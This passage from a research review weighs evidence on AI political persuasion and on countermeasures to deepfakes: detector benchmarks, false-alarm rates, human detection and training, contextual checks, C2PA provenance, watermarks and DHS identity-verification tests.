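Evidence from actual campaigns fits the field experiment better than the laboratory results. In the blog essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, which draws on news reports and other published sources, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on politics. He cites a campaign in the 2026 midterm elections that sent voters text messages from AI chatbots. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 12.9 points, the immediate effect in the Hackenburg experiments, average opinion among all the targeted voters would have shifted by only about 0.2 points.

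His argument from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Many things can make polls wrong, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Moreover, the experiments tested conversations rather than advertisements.

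For foreign campaigns, Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its products. None of the report's five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads among real audiences. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering. The report covers only operations that OpenAI found, and a more successful one might have been better hidden. It adds to the record of foreign operators using generative AI before January 2025, but there is still no evidence that such campaigns change many people's minds. Their main obstacle appears to be getting people to pay attention.

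## Evidence on the countermeasures: detection, training, context and provenance

Tests published since January 2025 give good reason not to rely on detection software alone. They support the interest in human training and contextual analysis that Edwards found in the DHS report.

### Detection software

A detector is usually a neural network trained on real and fake examples. It scores each new file, and files above a chosen threshold count as fake. Researchers often rate detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake file higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

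In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that had actually circulated. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit checking service. For each type of material, the table compares three open-source detectors' scores on their original laboratory tests with their scores on this collection.

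| Material | Open-source AUC, laboratory | Open-source AUC, circulated | Best commercial accuracy, circulated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 82% |

Most of the open-source detectors did little better than guessing. Many laboratory collections consist of older face swaps, while the circulated videos included some that mixed real and fake faces or altered only objects and backgrounds. Background music, which forgers often add, also made fake audio harder to detect. This collection is probably harder to classify than an ordinary stream of posts, because people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves. The commercial detectors' audio score, however, is inflated, because when the researchers could not tell from a clip's source whether it was real, they labeled it fake only if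 at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Retraining improves detection. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that a simple open model with better-chosen training settings reached 81% accuracy on the images, almost matching the best commercial product. Much of the commercial advantage therefore seems to come from training data and upkeep rather than secret techniques. But defenders need examples of current fakes to retrain on, and new generators keep appearing.

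In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well tools detect political fakes, using 232 images and 173 videos that had spread on social media between 2018 and September 2025. The best commercial tool classified 93.5% of the images correctly and missed about 6% of the fakes. However, most of the collection was fake, so a program that labeled everything fake would have been right on about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Only four of the nine commercial image tools did better than that, and none of the three video tools did.

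Lin and colleagues also tested three detectors from a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. On images, they classified between 81% and 99% of the fakes as real. The researchers suggest that the detectors were trained on a narrow range of generators and may not have been updated since the program ended. An agency that buys a detector and leaves it unchanged can expect it to fail within a few years, though this result doesn't show that government detectors are bad in general.

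*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large test of detectors on video that AI generates from scratch. It used 2,420 clips of a single person speaking, made with seven recent video generators, and 271 real clips. Nine academic detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.70. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one new generator, its AUC rose above 0.93 for three of the four commercial generators but stayed at about 0.70 for the fourth. Retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered its average AUC. The clips came from a laboratory and the test included no commercial detectors, so the results are better evidence of how quickly detectors become outdated than of the best protection available today.

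### False alarms when forgeries are rare

Even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, give a hypothetical example. Suppose an organization receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are attacks. Its defense stops 90% of the attacks and wrongly interrupts only 1% of legitimate calls:

- it stops 90 attacks (90% of 100);
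- it interrupts 999 legitimate calls (1% of 99,900);
- of its 1,089 alarms, only 90, or 8.3%, are correct.

Staff would face about eleven false alarms for every attack they stopped. The general formula appears in Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review by researchers at Tencent:

share of alarms that are correct = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of items that are fake, t is the share of fakes that the detector catches and f is the share of genuine items that it flags by mistake. If 1% of the calls were attacks, nearly half of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

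A real detector shows the same effect. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined an image detector that combined several others. If 1% of images were fake, only 13% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 57% for one of its components, because the combined detector flagged genuine images about nine times as often. In 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* estimated that there might be fewer than one deepfake per million real videos. AI video is far more common now, but the share of deepfakes still varies widely between settings.

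Detectors are therefore more useful where fakes are already likely. A newsroom checking videos that readers have reported, or a bank checking unusual transfers, will see a much higher share of fakes than a platform scanning every upload. Their usefulness also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. An extra phone call before a large payment is a minor nuisance, but delaying the response to a genuine emergency call could lead to deaths.

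### People and training

People are not a dependable substitute. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%. The confidence interval, 48.9% to 62.1%, includes 50%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Accuracy differed greatly between kinds of fakes, and most of the studies predate the current generators.

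In a more recent test, Shykula and colleagues showed about 118 student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, muted five-second clips from the researchers' new collection and two older ones. The students caught 52.6% of the AI-generated videos in the new collection, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the older ones. They labeled only 24% of the real videos in the new collection as fake, so they were about twice as likely to suspect a fake as a real video. The researchers' description of the 52.6% figure as barely above chance is therefore slightly too pessimistic.

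The students could not tell one generator's clips from real videos when the generator started from a frame of a real video. They flagged 25% of these clips, almost exactly the rate at which they flagged real ones. Several detectors did comparatively well on the same clips, with an AUC of around 0.8, so they must have picked up traces that people could not see. Sound and longer clips might have helped the students.

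People did better than software in another study, *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), which compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On phone videos of everyday activities, people were right 78% of the time and the detectors 54%. People and software tended to make different mistakes, so combining their judgments improved the results. That improvement is a better argument for keeping people involved than their accuracy alone.

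The evidence on training is mixed. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans: written tips, visual demonstrations, a game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how AI makes the images. The lessons improved people's ability to recognize deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones.

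Another experiment, *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, found a much smaller benefit. Participants who had a short training session did only 2.8 points better than untrained ones, and they became worse at recognizing real faces. That is a serious drawback, because a course that mainly makes people suspicious would add to the liar's dividend. Detecting fake voices may be even harder to teach. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand made almost no difference.

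In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies and found that people's accuracy averaged 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection. That is considerably higher than in the other experiments, but people were still wrong in more than a third of their judgments. Training people to check a request before acting on it should stay useful for longer than training them to look for visible flaws, which developers keep removing.

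### Contextual analysis

Ho and colleagues describe two incidents in which such checks worked without anyone having to decide whether a face or voice was synthetic. Someone impersonating a Ferrari executive failed when an employee asked a question that only the real executive could answer. In Japan in 2026, an employer suspected a job applicant of using a deepfake and asked the applicant to come in person. The applicant withdrew, and later checks linked the submitted identity to a real executive.

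Ho and colleagues propose three checks that people or software could apply during a call. The first is whether the caller has the identity and authority they claim, which a call back to a known number can establish. The second is whether the request fits normal procedure, and the third is whether the caller uses pressure such as urgency or secrecy. The call in their invented example fails all three checks. A supposed chief executive orders a wire transfer, tells the employee to skip the approval form and refuses to let them consult the finance chief.

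Real executives are sometimes in a hurry too, so software that relies on tone would interrupt some legitimate calls. It would also have to process private conversations, while a callback doesn't require recording anything. Ho and colleagues have not yet tested whether the checks prevent more fraud than a detector alone. The two incidents are encouraging, but companies are more willing to talk about successful defenses than failed ones.

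The best evidence for contextual analysis of images and recordings comes from how Chandra and colleagues labelled the items in their collection as real or fake. Their team searched for the original source, judged whether it was trustworthy, compared clips with full-length recordings, read the work of professional fact-checkers and looked for visible signs of AI. When the team leader rechecked a sample of the labels, at most 2.1% changed between real and fake. The recheck makes the method look more accurate than it is, because two people can make the same mistake and the team left out items it could not settle. Still, the researchers trusted the method enough to use its labels to grade every detector.

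That work was done by hand, and DHS was interested in automated tools. The closest published test is the part of Lin and colleagues' study that covered AI chatbots, some of which can search the internet. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, had an AUC of 0.97 on the political images and 0.85 on the videos, where the best commercial detector reached 0.78. The researchers suggest that online searches may have helped, but they did not test the chatbots with and without them. Many of these fakes were already well known, so a search could have found an article debunking them, which would not be possible for a brand-new fake.

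### Signed records and watermarks

The main standard for signed provenance records is C2PA, known to the public as Content Credentials. A camera or editing program attaches statements about the file, such as which device or AI tool produced it and how it was later changed, and adds a cryptographic signature. Anyone can then check whether the statements have been altered since they were signed. Jia and colleagues point out that the signature does not prove that the statements were complete or that the scene was real.

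These records are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without them, and many ordinary conversions strip them out. A missing record therefore doesn't prove that a picture is fake, because most genuine pictures don't have one either.

A watermark is harder to remove than a signed record because it is a pattern in the pixels or sound itself, which software can recognize but people usually cannot. It holds less information, but it can point to a fuller record stored elsewhere, so the two work well together. How well a watermark survives depends on what happens to the image. In one set of tests that Jia and colleagues report, software found VINE-R, one of the strongest watermarks, in 99.8% of images after an AI model redrew them, but in only 36% after another model turned the images into video. An older watermark, RivaGAN, survived redrawing in just 11% of cases.

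Attackers can also forge a watermark. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of one family of watermarks, which found that an attacker could need only a single marked image to remove the mark or copy it onto something else. A copied mark could make a genuine photograph look AI-made, which would help anyone who wanted to dismiss it.

For the threats that concern DHS, the larger problem is that adversaries can choose not to use watermarks or provenance labels. A foreign intelligence service can run an open model without a watermark and has no reason to sign its fakes honestly. Provenance is more promising as a way to verify genuine content. For example, an emergency agency could sign its announcements, and newsrooms could check the signature before repeating them. This would work only if people knew to look for the signature.

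NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), published in final form two months before the DHS report, states that "none of these techniques offer comprehensive solutions on their own." NIST added that nobody had fully examined how well many of them work, and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. It recommended several layers of protection for uses that need high accuracy, such as election security. It also warned that technical checks can create false confidence, because a genuine picture with a valid record can still mislead people when shown out of context.

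### Identity checks

The Directorate has run its own tests on the related problem of verifying people's identities online. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally tested commercial systems on three tasks: matching a selfie to the photograph on an identity document, confirming that a live person is in front of the camera, and telling genuine documents from fraudulent ones. The Directorate set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

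Selfie matching went fairly well. The Directorate tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all the thresholds and five met all the goals.

Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes tests of seven anonymous ID document validation systems on documents from Maryland and California and on fraudulent ones that a DHS forensic laboratory helped supply. Five accepted too many fraudulent documents. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones. Only one system met the minimum threshold on every measure.

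Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best of 18 systems let no attacks through in a test of whether a live person was present. Results can vary widely by product. In an earlier round, one system missed 88% of attacks that used screens or printouts, while the median system missed 2%, according to Biometric Update. The type of smartphone also made a significant difference.

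These tests are only partly relevant to deepfakes, because they measure whether a system detects something false in front of the camera, such as a photograph or a mask. An attacker can instead replace the camera's video feed with a deepfake, which a system that detects every printed photograph may still miss. The poor document results matter regardless, because even a perfect match between a face and the photograph on a document doesn't show that the document is genuine.

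### Research funding

Federal support for this research has become less certain. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research, withdrew grants for work on misinformation. Such work includes studies of how false claims spread and how people judge them, so the withdrawal probably hurts research on training and context more than it hurts the development of detection software. DARPA's detection program had already ended by the time Lin and colleagues tested its products.

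Other federal work has continued. The Directorate ran its identity tests through 2025, and the AI Action Plan recommends that NIST consider building on its evaluations of deepfake detectors. But some of the most useful recent evidence did not depend on the US government. Chandra and colleagues credit Camp.org as a funder, and the European Union supported the work of Shykula and colleagues.

The choice of research topics matters as well as the amount of money. Fraunhofer AISEC's *The Deepfakes We Missed* summarizes a 2026 analysis that compared 438 papers on deepfake detection with records of actual harm, including FBI fraud reports and data on child sexual abuse images. The analysis found that the threats researchers studied differed significantly from the harm people suffered.
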